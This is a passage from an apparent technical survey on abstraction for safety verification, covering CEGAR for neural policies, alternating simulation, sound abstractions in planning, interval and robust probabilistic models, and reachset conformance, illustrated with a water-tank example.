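The proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours. The practical limit was around 80 formulas, although two proofs for the 8-puzzle used more than 120. The program used a simple search rule that first explores the abstract states most similar to an unsafe one. Without this rule, it solved seven fewer policies.

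For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the policies into the input language of the model checker nuXmv and ran six of its methods. Five of the six can in principle prove safety, but none proved any policy safe. One of them is a form of CEGAR that projects the model onto a few variables and adds more as needed. It found all six violations and timed out on everything else. Vinzent and colleagues attribute the failures to the translation, which introduces a case distinction for every neuron, more than general-purpose tools can handle well. Projection may also suit neural policies poorly, because a network can use every variable in each decision, so dropping even one can make its choice uncertain.

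nuXmv did better at finding violations. On three of the six unsafe policies, at least one of its methods was 10 to 100 times faster than the new program, while on the transport problems the new program was usually much faster. These violations were short, at most four steps long.

In a follow-up, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (2023), Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to choose the formulas more carefully. They first identified variables whose values could shift from those of the witness towards those of the reached state without changing the policy's choice, then refined only on the remaining variables. This sometimes made the loop faster, but none of the versions they tried was clearly the best.

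### Where policy verification stands in 2026

Research has since moved away from such methods. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) find that verification with discrete abstract models offers the strongest guarantees and supports the widest range of claims, but scales worst. They also consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model describes a robot's environment faithfully. Most recent work instead bounds the states a robot can reach, or looks for a mathematical function that proves the robot stays within a safe region. Manganaris and colleagues expect further progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees, such as probabilistic ones. Many of the tools still handle only fairly small networks of a simple type, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models.

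*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the most mature tools check single decisions. They can prove, for example, that a robot facing an obstacle never drives forward, even if its sensors are slightly wrong. Such a check needs no model of the environment, but it cannot rule out a series of individually acceptable decisions that ends in a collision. Verification over many steps can rule this out, but it remains limited to small problems and has no standard benchmarks.

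Policies with an internal memory cause a further difficulty for any method that relies on replay, because an over-approximation may include memory contents that no real history produces. To recognise a counterexample based on such contents as spurious, the verifier must determine which contents are possible, and Marzari and colleagues point out that standard methods cannot determine this.

Marzari and colleagues also note that most methods assume the environment's behaviour is known or accurately approximated. CEGAR depends on this assumption both when it takes new detail from the concrete model and when it uses that model to decide which alarms are false. Suppose the real drain can clog, but the engineers' most detailed model is variant A. The six-state model without the drain raises an alarm, which is correct for the real tank. The program replays the path on variant A, finds that the drain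 stays clear, classifies the alarm as spurious and restores $D$. It then proves that the tank never overflows. Further refinement would not bring the clog back, because it can restore only details that the concrete model contains.

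## Proving a plan safe when it depends on what the agent can do

The safety claims so far covered all paths, no matter who takes each step. But many systems stay safe only because someone intervenes, such as an operator who shuts off the water in time. The claim is then that the operator can prevent a bad state. An over-approximation can make this claim look true when it is false, because it may give the operator abilities that the real operator lacks.

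### A shut-off that needs the key

Suppose a supply line now fills variant B's tank automatically. Filling becomes an outside event that needs no key but has the same effects as before. On each turn, the operator can wait, fetch the key, or use the key to shut off the supply permanently. At most one outside event follows each turn, either the supply filling the tank once or the drain clogging. As before, the tank starts low, the drain is clear, and the operator doesn't have the key.

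If the operator only waits, three outside events (fill, clog, fill) cause an overflow. Fetching the key on the first turn and shutting off the supply on the second prevents this. The operator can wait a little first, but must fetch the key before the tank is high and the drain is blocked, because fetching it after that takes up the last turn before the next fill.

Dropping the precondition that shutting off requires the key gives a model that contains every concrete path, so it is an over-approximation. In this model, the operator can safely wait until the tank is high and the drain is blocked before shutting off the supply. A real operator who follows this strategy arrives at the valve without the key, and the tank overflows. If the key is lost and "fetch" is impossible, the abstract operator still has a safe strategy, but the real operator has none.

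The claim about the operator is that some choice of actions makes every resulting path avoid the bad states. Extra outcomes in the abstract model make this claim harder to prove, so they can cause only false alarms, but extra actions for the operator make it easier to prove and can lead to a false proof. This problem does not arise for a fixed policy, like the neural networks that Vinzent and colleagues verified, because no choice of actions remains and an over-approximation of the policy's paths is enough.

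### Fewer actions and more outcomes

Let $U(s)$ be the set of actions available to the operator in the concrete state $s$. Let $F(s,u)$ be the set of states that may follow when the operator takes action $u$, including the effect of any outside event. The abstract model has corresponding sets $\hat U(a)$ and $\hat F(a,u)$ for each abstract state $a$. A strategy picks one available action in every state. A safe abstract strategy also works in the concrete model if, for every concrete state $s$ with $\alpha(s) = a$,

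$$\hat U(a) \subseteq U(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(F(s,u)) \subseteq \hat F(a,u) \ \text{ for every } u \in \hat U(a).$$

The first condition means that every action available in the abstract state $a$ is also available in all the concrete states that $a$ stands for. The second means that every concrete outcome of such an action appears in the abstract model.

This is enough because the real operator can look up the abstract state $\alpha(s)$ and follow the abstract strategy. The first condition ensures that the operator can take the action the strategy prescribes there. The second ensures that every possible next state corresponds to one of the abstract outcomes, for which the strategy again prescribes an action. Repeating the argument shows that the concrete path corresponds to an abstract path that follows the strategy. No such abstract path reaches a bad state, so the concrete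 path doesn't either.

If the abstraction map drops the key, the abstract state (high, blocked) represents both an operator who has the key and one who doesn't. Under the first condition, "shut off" therefore can't be available in this or any other abstract state. The proof fails because the abstract model doesn't record whether the operator has the key, even though the real operator could fetch it in time.

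If the map drops the drain instead, the abstract operator can still shut off the supply after fetching the key. Any fill of a high tank may now cause an overflow. But if the operator fetches the key at once and then shuts off the supply, there is time for only one fill, which takes the tank from low to high, so the proof succeeds. For the original tank in variant A, the proof succeeded when the map dropped the key and failed when it dropped the drain. Which variables a model can omit therefore depends on the claim as well as on the system.

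*Counterexample-guided Planning* applies the same rule to games between an agent and an opponent, where some moves may be random. In the abstract game, the agent can use only must-transitions, which every concrete state in the abstract state can match, while the opponent can use all the may-transitions. If the states carry rewards, each abstract state gets the lowest reward among its concrete states. In one example with eleven concrete states, the agent can secure an average reward of 0.7 in the concrete game but only 0.15 in the abstract one. The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, because the agent can always secure at least as much in the concrete game as in the abstract one.

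### Counterexamples that are strategies

When the abstract operator has no safe strategy, the real operator may still have one, because the abstraction removed some actions and added some outcomes. *Counterexample-guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) extends CEGAR to this problem. A counterexample here is a strategy for the opponent that leads to a bad state whatever the operator does. A single path to a bad state is not enough, because the operator might have acted differently along the way. If the operator has no choices, the method reduces to ordinary CEGAR.

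In the tank model without the key, the opponent wins by filling the tank, clogging the drain and filling the tank again. The method in *Counterexample-guided Planning* checks such a strategy against the concrete states. Where the opponent moves, it looks for concrete states in which the planned move is possible. Where the agent moves, it looks for concrete states that offer the agent a better move than the abstract model does. When the tank is high and the drain is blocked, an agent with the key can do better by shutting off the supply, so the method can split this abstract state by whether the agent has the key. Ordinary CEGAR only removes behaviours that cannot happen, but this refinement can also restore actions that the agent really has.

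### Choosing an action from the abstract state alone

The two conditions are a strict version of alternating simulation, a relation that Alur, Henzinger and colleagues introduced in *Alternating Refinement Relations* (1998). In alternating simulation, the real agent may carry out an abstract action differently in each concrete state. For every concrete state $s$ that $a$ stands for,

$$\forall \hat u \in \hat U(a) \ \ \exists u \in U(s): \quad \alpha(F(s,u)) \subseteq \hat F(a, \hat u).$$

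A program can check this relation in polynomial time. A related comparison of whole runs, instead of single steps, takes exponential time in the worst case. *Alternating Refinement Relations* also characterises both relations in ATL, a temporal logic for claims about what some components of a system can achieve against the others.

Alternating simulation allows a different concrete action in each state, which can be a problem if the agent cannot tell those states apart. Suppose the water may come through either of two pipes, each with its own valve. The abstract model has a single action, "shut off", and omits which pipe is in use. Alternating simulation holds because closing the right valve stops the water in each concrete state, but an operator who knows only the abstract state does not know which valve to close.

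Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, point out that this often happens in practice, because a controller usually receives rounded measurements, not the exact state. They therefore require the abstract and concrete actions to be the same, which gives the two conditions above. In the example with two pipes, the abstract model then needs a separate action for each valve, and the safe strategy is to fetch the key and close the valves one after the other. This still prevents an overflow, because an overflow takes three outside events and only two can occur before the second valve is closed.

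The conditions also cover inaccurate sensors. If the level is close to the boundary between low and high, the gauge might show either, so both readings count as abstract states for the same concrete state. Reissig and colleagues require the abstract model to include every reading that could follow an action, whereas alternating simulation requires only one.

The stricter relation also allows a smaller controller. With alternating simulation, the finished controller may have to contain the whole abstract model, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions. With the stricter relation, the abstract controller needs only an added component that converts measurements into abstract states. Reissig and colleagues also prove that the relation's conditions are necessary if every controller designed for the abstract model is to work this way. They demonstrate the method by planning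 a path for an autonomous vehicle and landing an aircraft.

Engineers who design systems from components follow a similar principle: a component may accept more inputs than its specification requires and produce fewer outputs than the specification allows. Software testers developed their own relations for deciding whether a program conforms to its specification. Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019) report in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* that these relations coincide with the alternating relations when the systems are deterministic.

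### Choices that belong to the agent

When an abstract action has several possible outcomes, a proof depends on who chooses among them. Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, consider a robot that can approach a block from the left or the right. If the model drops the direction, putting down a block may leave the gripper on either side. If the model also treats the side as outside the robot's control, no plan is guaranteed to leave the gripper on the left, even though the robot can achieve this by approaching from the left. The model should therefore let the robot choose the outcome, which is called angelic nondeterminism.

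Suppose the model instead drops the variable for whether the robot is holding the block. "Put down" then moves the block in some concrete states and does nothing in others. The robot cannot choose between these outcomes, so the plan has to cover both. Computer scientists call this demonic nondeterminism.

Srivastava and colleagues build on work from 2007 by Marthi, Russell and Wolfe about high-level actions. A high-level action, such as "water the tank", can be carried out by many different sequences of ordinary actions, and the agent chooses the sequence. Let $R(s,h)$ be the set of states in which the agent can end up by carrying out the high-level action $h$ from state $s$. Computing this set exactly may take too long, so a planner uses a pessimistic set $R^-$ and an optimistic set $R^+$ with

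$$R^-(s,h) \subseteq R(s,h) \subseteq R^+(s,h).$$

If the pessimistic set contains a goal state, some way of carrying out the action reaches the goal. If the optimistic set contains no goal state, the action can't reach the goal however it is carried out, and the planner can discard it without examining the individual sequences. If only the optimistic set contains a goal state, the planner has to examine those sequences. For a plan with several high-level actions, the planner applies each action to every state in the set that the previous action produced.

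Take the original tank, which the operator fills by hand, with a drain that stays blocked. Let "water the tank" mean fetching the key and then filling the tank any number of times. The operator can end with the tank at any of its three levels, always with the key in hand. Suppose the pessimistic set contains only the state with a high level, and the optimistic set contains all three of these end states. The pessimistic set then proves that the operator can reach a high level. The optimistic set proves that the operator cannot end with the key on its hook.

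The two sets also prove different safety claims. If the optimistic set contains no bad state, the action ends safely however the operator carries it out. Here that proof fails because the set contains an overflow. But the pessimistic set contains a safe state, so the operator can end safely by filling the tank only once. This second proof would not hold if a faulty timer decided how often to fill the tank, since the operator could no longer choose. Both sets describe only where an action ends. That is enough to check for an overflow, which is permanent, but checking for a temporary danger also requires looking at the states along the way.

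Such guarantees can be hard to obtain for real robots. Srivastava and colleagues describe a robot that empties a dishwasher using a model that omits the exact shapes and positions of the dishes. The robot may try to pick up a plate while a spatula blocks every path for its arm. The first condition would remove "pick up the plate" from the model, since the action is impossible in some of the represented states. The model also omits the arm's speed and path, so the second condition would require it to allow for broken dishes all over the kitchen at every movement. Srivastava and colleagues propose marking such effects as undetermined and having a separate geometry program check each abstract plan, much as ABSTRIPS checks its plans at lower levels.

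### Two meanings of "sound abstraction"

Like Bäckström and Jonsson, many planning researchers use "sound" differently from verification researchers. In planning, the word often means that the agent can carry out abstract plans. In both fields, a result proved in the abstract model should also hold in the concrete one, but model checkers prove that no path reaches a bad state, while planners prove that a plan reaches a goal.

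The planning meaning is easiest to see in generalized planning, where one plan must solve a whole family of problems. Suppose the task is to clear block A, however many blocks are on top of it. *Guarantees for Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Bonet, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2019) uses an abstraction that records only the number $n$ of blocks above A. Its single action lowers $n$ whenever $n > 0$. The abstraction is sound in the paper's sense if, in every reachable state with $n > 0$, some real move takes a block off the pile. Repeating the action then clears A in every problem of the family.

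This would fail if blocks could lie on one another in a circle, since no block would then be free to move. Bonet and colleagues' method derives conditions under which an abstraction is sound, and for block-stacking problems one of these is that every tower ends in a clear block. The abstraction contains no action that raises $n$. A planner never needs one, since it would only undo progress, but a proof that A stays clear would need one, because somebody else might put a block on A.

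Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) give a stricter definition in *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*. They use the situation calculus, a logic in which every change results from an action, and translate each high-level action into a small program of low-level actions. In their example, a shipment has to get from a warehouse to a café. "Deliver" stands for unloading the shipment and getting a signature, and taking a route stands for driving along several roads. If the high-level description guarantees that a plan works, some low-level way of carrying it out must work too.

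Their definition also requires the reverse, that whenever the agent can carry out a high-level action at the low level, the high-level description allows it and gives the same result. So all ways of carrying out the same high-level actions must agree on everything the high-level description records. A tank model without the drain does not qualify, because "fill" sometimes leads to a high level and sometimes to an overflow. The requirement covers only low-level steps that are part of some high-level action. If the drain clogs outside any such action, even an abstraction that is sound in this sense can hide an overflow.

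| Field | What a sound abstraction guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| model checking | if no abstract path reaches a bad state, no concrete path does | abstract plans may be impossible to carry out |
| generalized planning (Bonet and colleagues) | an abstract plan reaches the goal in every concrete problem | the model may lack real behaviours |
| situation calculus (Banihashemi and colleagues) | abstract plans work, and whatever carries out an abstract action has an abstract counterpart | the model may lack events outside the abstract actions |
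| games (*Counterexample-guided Planning*) | a strategy that works in the abstract game has a concrete counterpart that works too | the abstract game may lack a safe strategy when a real one exists |

Programs can check some of these properties. In *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022) built a checker on the constraint solver Z3. It proved the abstraction sound within seconds in all seven domains they tried. Their basic notion of soundness requires that the agent can carry out every available abstract action. For whole planning problems, their full definition also requires the reverse direction, which matters when an action has several possible outcomes and the plan must work for all of them.

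### Abstractions written by a language model

Experts usually write such abstractions by hand. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-4o could do it instead. They gave GPT-4o a planning problem in PDDL, the standard language for such problems, with a short description and the purpose of the abstraction, such as leaving out the view from a hotel room. GPT-4o had to write a simpler version in PDDL. It attempted each of 35 new problems five times.

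Human experts compared the results with a sample solution and scored how many of the required changes were correct. They accepted solutions that differed from the sample if they were reasonable. Averaged over the problems of each type, the scores were:

| What GPT-4o had to simplify | Example | Problems | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a detail of an action | book a room without specifying the view | 10 | 99.7% |
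| a choice between actions | "book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" become "book accommodation" | 8 | 97% |
| a sequence of actions | entering a user name and a password becomes "log in" | 11 | 80% |
| a choice between sequences | holding a workshop on campus or online becomes one action | 6 | 61% |

The prompt included a worked example for every type but the first. Without the example, the score for choices between actions fell to 91%. GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at finding new statements to replace several old ones. In the hardest group, it often joined conditions with "or", although the prompt had forbidden this, and its explanations did not always match the PDDL it had written. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the models of late 2026, which would probably score higher.

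The validator VAL also checked the results for syntax errors, and the planner Fast Downward tried to solve the simplified problem. Neither would detect a missing precondition. If a language model simplified the tank by letting the operator shut off the supply without the key, the PDDL would be valid and the planner would find a plan, even a shorter one. The experts might notice the error, because the sample solutions are sound abstractions, but nobody formally verified that GPT-4o's were sound.

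Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance expect that a model checker could in principle compare the two versions, because the problems have finitely many objects and fully specified initial states. The check would also need a mapping from each abstract action to the concrete actions that carry it out, and GPT-4o did not have to provide one.

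## Averaging over a dropped variable or bounding its effect

In variant B the drain can clog at any time, and a safety proof has to cover the clog however unlikely it is. Engineers who know how often such faults occur may instead want to prove that an overflow is improbable. The usual model for such claims is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state based only on the current state and action.

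Dropping a variable from such a model merges states in which the same outcome may have different probabilities. The abstract model can record either the average of these probabilities or their range.

Suppose the tank gets a level sensor that is meant to stop each fill in time. A fill causes an overflow with probability 0.01 if the sensor is in good condition and 0.30 if it is degraded. The sensor is degraded 5% of the time, and the modeller drops the sensor's condition from the model.

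### Averages and intervals

Let $P(a' \mid s,u)$ be the probability that action $u$ leads from the concrete state $s$ to one of the states that $a'$ stands for. A weighted abstraction gives each concrete state a weight $w(s)$, so that the weights within each abstract state add up to 1, and takes the average:

$$\bar P(a' \mid a,u) = \sum_{s:\,\alpha(s)=a} w(s)\, P(a' \mid s,u).$$

An interval abstraction keeps the smallest and the largest value:

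$$\hat P(a' \mid a,u) = \Big[\min_{s:\,\alpha(s)=a} P(a' \mid s,u),\ \max_{s:\,\alpha(s)=a} P(a' \mid s,u)\Big].$$

Dean, Givan and Leach (1997), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, introduced models that bound a dropped variable's effect with intervals. For the tank with the sensor, averaging gives $0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.0245$, while bounding gives the interval from 0.01 to 0.30.

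The upper end of the interval is above zero exactly where existential abstraction has an arrow, since both need only one concrete state that can make the move. If all the weights are positive, the average is above zero in the same places. Averaging therefore preserves the possibility of an overflow, which removing the effect from "fill" did not, but it can give the overflow the wrong probability.

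### Ten fills

In the averaged model, the probability of an overflow within ten fills is $1 - 0.9755^{10}$, or about 22%. This is correct if the sensor's condition is set independently at random before each fill.

Now suppose instead that the condition persists, so that 5% of all tanks have a permanently degraded sensor and the rest have a good one. The overall probability is then

$$0.95\,(1 - 0.99^{10}) + 0.05\,(1 - 0.70^{10}) \approx 0.14 .$$

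It is lower because the risk is concentrated in a few tanks. A tank with a degraded sensor will almost certainly overflow within ten fills, but further failures of the same tank do not add to the total.

The average can also be far too low. If frost degrades the sensor and the operator fills the tank only in frost, every fill uses a degraded sensor, and the probability of an overflow within ten fills is about 97%.

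| Fills | Averaged model | Condition persists | Always degraded | Interval model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 30% | 1% to 30% |
| 5 | 12% | 8.8% | 83% | 4.9% to 83% |
| 10 | 22% | 14% | 97% | 9.6% to 97% |
| 20 | 39% | 22% | 99.9% | 18% to 99.9% |

Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022) explain in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* that fixed weights are wrong because the correct weights depend on what has happened so far. When the sensor's condition persists, every fill without an overflow is evidence that the sensor is good. After nine such fills, the probability that it is degraded has fallen from 5% to about 0.2%. The probability that the next fill causes an overflow has fallen from 2.45% to 1.07%, but the averaged model still uses 2.45% for every fill.

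A model could update the weights after every step, but it would then have to track the history, which may take more work than the abstraction saved. Congeduti and Oliehoek warn that with fixed weights, the policy that looks best in the abstract model can be arbitrarily bad in the concrete one. The weights also depend on the plan. The 5% figure describes normal operation, but a planner that decides when to fill the tank can change it, and the averaged model won't show the change.

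### Why the interval gives a bound

An interval model gives an upper bound if we assume that an opponent picks the probabilities at every step to make reaching a bad state as likely as possible. The opponent may pick any values that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. Let $\hat V_k(a)$ be the highest probability of reaching a bad state within $k$ steps that the opponent can achieve from the abstract state $a$. Let $V_k(s)$ be the real probability from the concrete state $s$ when the operator follows the same policy, which chooses actions based only on the abstract state.

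The claim is that $V_k(s) \le \hat V_k(\alpha(s))$ for every $k$. For $k = 0$ this holds because an abstract state is bad whenever it stands for a bad concrete state. It also holds for every $k$ if $\alpha(s)$ is bad, because $\hat V_k(\alpha(s))$ is then 1. Otherwise, if the claim holds for $k$ steps and the policy chooses $u$, then

$$V_{k+1}(s) \;\le\; \sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s,u)\, \hat V_k(a') \;\le\; \hat V_{k+1}(\alpha(s)).$$

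The first inequality follows from applying the claim for $k$ steps to each possible next state. The second holds because the real probabilities in $s$ are among those the opponent may pick. The opponent can pick differently at every step, so the bound covers a sensor whose condition persists, one whose condition changes at random and one that is degraded whenever the operator uses the tank. If the operator's actions are unknown, the opponent can choose those as well. Averaging gives no such guarantee, because the real probabilities in $s$ may be worse than the average.

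Dean and colleagues state the corresponding result for rewards. They point out that the original model is generally not in the family of models the intervals describe, even though the bounds apply to it. With the persistent sensor, for example, the probability falls from 0.0245 to 0.0107 over ten fills, so no single number between 0.01 and 0.30 can represent it, but every value lies within the interval.

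Researchers in planning had already defined soundness for probabilistic actions in a similar way. Doan and Haddawy (1996), in *Sound Abstraction of Probabilistic Actions in The Constraint Mass Assignment Framework*, describe what a planner knows about the current state by a set of probability distributions, an idea that also appears, as imprecise probability, in proposals for safe AI. Let $w$ be the set before the plan starts. For an abstract plan $p$ and every concrete plan $p_i$ that carries it out, they require

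$$\text{project}(p, w) \supseteq \text{exec}(p_i, w).$$

The left side is the set of distributions the planner predicts, and the right side is the set that can result. "Sound" therefore means what it does in verification, except that it applies to sets of distributions instead of sets of paths.

A single distribution cannot meet this requirement if two concrete versions of an action lead to different distributions. For example, a fill has a 1% chance of an overflow with a good sensor and a 30% chance with a degraded one. The averaged prediction of 2.45% matches neither, but the set of all distributions with an overflow chance between 1% and 30% includes both. Doan and Haddawy used such abstractions in a planner called DRIPS, which found the best of 6,206 plans for a medical problem after evaluating fewer than 600.

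### An opponent who chooses the weights

Abstract robust models use the weighted-average formula, but the opponent chooses the weights separately for each abstract state and action. If the opponent always chooses the same weights, the result is a weighted abstraction. With any weights, the average lies between the minimum and the maximum. Congeduti and Oliehoek conclude that every weighted model is also a possible robust model, and every robust model is also a possible interval model.

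If the opponent is free to choose any weights, a robust model gives a guaranteed bound too. The proof is the same as for intervals, because the opponent can put all the weight on the state that the system is really in. The bound can also be tighter, because an interval model does not record which probabilities belong together. Suppose a long fill has four possible outcomes, and the abstraction drops the drain:

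| Outcome | Drain clear | Drain blocked | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| level becomes high | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| level stays low | 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| overflow | 0 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 |
| pump burns out | 0.2 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |

The probability of damage is 0.2 whether the drain is clear or blocked, so it is 0.2 for every choice of weights. But the intervals also allow an overflow with probability 0.2, a burnt-out pump with probability 0.2 and a high level with probability 0.6. The interval model therefore gives an upper bound of 0.4 on the probability of damage, twice the real value. In the sensor example the two kinds of model agree, because a fill has only two outcomes.

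Petrik and Subramanian, in *RAAM* (2014), limit the opponent's freedom by starting from fixed weights and letting the absolute changes within each abstract state sum to at most $\omega$. With $\omega = 0$, the model is a weighted abstraction and gives a probability of 22% over ten fills. With $\omega = 2$, the opponent can choose any weights, and the probability is 97%. With $\omega = 0.1$, the opponent can raise the weight of the degraded sensor from 5% to 10%, which gives 0.039 per fill and about 33% over ten fills.

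The 33% bound is valid if the sensor's condition persists, because the correct weight then never rises above 5% and never moves further from it than $\omega$ allows. The bound is wrong for the operator who fills the tank only in frost, where the correct weight is 100%. A limit on the opponent therefore needs its own justification. Petrik and Subramanian prove a similar condition for rewards, which requires the permitted weights to include the share of time the system spends in each merged state under every policy in question.

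Their own aim was to find better policies. Let $\gamma$ be the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how much the best policy's value varies among merged states. With fixed weights, a policy computed from the abstract model can be worth up to $4\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ less than the best policy that treats merged states alike. If the opponent has complete freedom, the limit is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, that is $200\varepsilon$ instead of $39{,}600\varepsilon$. A planner that assumes an opponent is less likely to choose policies that look good only because of an error in the averages, because it assigns them lower values.

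### How intervals widen and how refinement narrows them

When Doan and Haddawy combine two actions into one, they multiply the lower ends of the probability intervals together and do the same with the upper ends. The probability that a fill goes well lies between 0.70 and 0.99, so the probability that ten fills all go well lies between $0.70^{10}$ and $0.99^{10}$, or about 3% and 90%. If each fill's interval has width $\delta$, the bounds after $n$ fills can be up to $n\delta$ apart. An interval no wider than 0.001 is therefore enough to keep the bounds within one percentage point of each other over ten fills, but the same guarantee over a thousand fills requires an interval no wider than 0.00001.

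Some of the widening comes from losing information about how the steps are connected. An earlier version of Doan and Haddawy's method merged all the intervals into a single list after every action, which discarded constraints between them and gave looser results. The later version keeps the intervals in a tree, but if each set of states in the tree is compatible with two cases of the next action, ten actions multiply the work by 1,024.

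The other remedy is to merge fewer states. Dean and colleagues let the user set a limit on the width of the intervals. Their program begins with large groups of states and checks whether the states in each group have nearly the same probability of moving to every other group. If the difference exceeds the limit, the program splits the group and checks again. In the sensor example, any limit below 0.29 separates tanks with a good sensor from tanks with a degraded one, and each group then has an exact probability. If the model also records that a sensor's condition persists and that 5% of tanks start with a degraded sensor, it gives the correct 14%. Dean and colleagues tried the program only on toy problems and cautioned against reading much into the results.

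Later work applied the idea to neural networks. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) divides the possible inputs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network into small cells. A verification tool determines which actions the network might choose in each cell, and a Markov decision process built from these actions gives the probability of a collision. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) bounds the probability that a policy fails within a fixed number of steps when its actions sometimes go wrong.

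In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) use intervals for networks that choose actions at random. For each region of states, their program computes the lowest and highest probability with which the network might choose each action. If the range is too wide, the program splits the region. In one test, a car had to stay behind another for seven steps. When the program allowed ranges up to 0.5 wide, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 62%, and the run took 29 minutes. With a limit of 0.33, the bound fell to 8.4% and the run took 85 minutes.

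The shape of the regions also matters. In another test, the policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. Rectangular regions gave an upper bound of 63%, while octagons gave zero in about the same time. The policy was the same in both runs, so the whole 63% came from the abstraction. Building the abstract models took most of the time, and within a three-hour limit Bacci and Parker could typically check no more than 6 to 20 steps.

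### Bounding the probability of harm under a neural policy

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, remove the limit on the number of steps. They extend the CEGAR loop for neural policies, which previously treated random outcomes as possible but ignored their probabilities. The new program takes a threshold, such as 20%, and decides whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays within it from every permitted start state, however an opponent resolves the choices that have no probabilities.

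In this method, each abstract transition stores a complete distribution over the next abstract states, rather than an average or an interval. The transition is included only if there is a concrete state in which the policy chooses the action and the action has that distribution. For the long fill, the abstract model would keep the columns for both the clear drain and the blocked drain, so the bound on damage would be 0.2. A robust model gives the same bound, because an opponent who could also mix the columns would gain nothing.

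Counterexamples are harder to check than before. A single path to a bad state no longer refutes the claim, because its probability may be tiny. A counterexample is now a strategy for the opponent under which all the paths to bad states together exceed the limit. The program collects these paths, starting with the most probable, until their total is high enough, and then tests whether they are real. The test can fail for several reasons:

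- The system cannot follow one of the paths.
- The system could follow it, but the policy would choose a different action.
- Each path is possible, but no single start state allows enough of them.

The last problem arises only when a counterexample needs more than one path. Suppose the limit is 0.3. One path leads to an overflow with probability 0.2 if the drain starts blocked, and another leads to a burnt-out pump with probability 0.2 if it starts clear. The total of 0.4 exceeds the limit, but the two paths have different start states. The program then adds formulas that separate those states. It may occasionally reject a real counterexample, but Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still ends with a correct verdict.

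A second version of the program searches for the probability itself. It moves the limit up or down, keeps the formulas it has already found, and stops when its lower and upper bounds are at most 0.05 apart. Vinzent and colleagues tested it on 32 cases from their 2022 benchmark problems, modified to include dangerous random events. Blocks may fall onto the table, tiles may slide to an unsafe position, and a truck with more than one package may drop one. Each run had 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

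| Problem | Cases | Finished, upper bound below 100% | Finished, harm at least 95% likely | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 blocks | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 8-puzzle | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| transport | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| total | 32 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Even the best of these guarantees is weak. For one policy with four blocks, the probability of harm is between 17% and 19%, and every other policy has an upper bound of at least 27%. The lower bounds show that the upper bounds are high mainly because the policies themselves are risky, and that the abstraction adds very little. In three of the unfinished cases, the program had reached upper bounds of 42%, 44% and 65%. In the other thirteen, the upper bound was still 100%.

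Adding probabilities to the abstract model took little time, but checking counterexamples often took a lot. In eight cases the program had to collect more than 10,000 paths at once, and six of these runs did not finish. The program had particular trouble with policies that choose only among the actions possible in the current state, and 9 of those 13 runs did not finish. Five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers did much worse. Only Storm completed any case, and it took 180 seconds where the new program took less than 80.

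A loose limit can be quicker to prove than a tight one. For a policy whose probability of harm lies between 27% and 28%, the program took 399 seconds to prove that the probability is at most 50% and 805 seconds to prove that it is at most 30%.

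## Checking that a model covers the behaviour of a physical system

A model checker computes its abstract model from a concrete one, and refinement can restore only details that the concrete model contains. For a computer chip, the design can serve as the concrete model, but nobody has a complete model of a real tank, whose pipes rust and whose drain collects leaves. Engineers therefore have to use measurements to support the claim that a model covers everything a physical system does.

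Mitsch and Platzer (2016) remark in *ModelPlex* that every model of a physical system deviates from that system. A deviation does not invalidate a safety proof if the model allows the system's real behaviour along with other behaviours. A conformance relation formally defines how a model must relate to the real system, and *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares several such relations.

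### Reachset conformance

Engineers usually fit a model so that its average error is small. Such a model predicts the most likely behaviour but does not bound how far a single run may deviate from it. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) draws a similar distinction for learned world models in autonomous vehicles and robots. These models predict well but usually do not represent the uncertainty bounds and operating limits that a safety claim depends on.

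A reachset-conformant model predicts a set of possible outcomes for each moment. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace the idea to work by Althoff and Dolan on road vehicles in 2012 and the formal definition to Roehm, Althoff and colleagues in 2016. Let a test case $m$ consist of a starting state and a sequence of inputs, and let $\mathcal Y_k^{(m)}(S)$ be the set of outputs that a system $S$ can produce at step $k$ of that test case. A model $M$ conforms to the real system $T$ if

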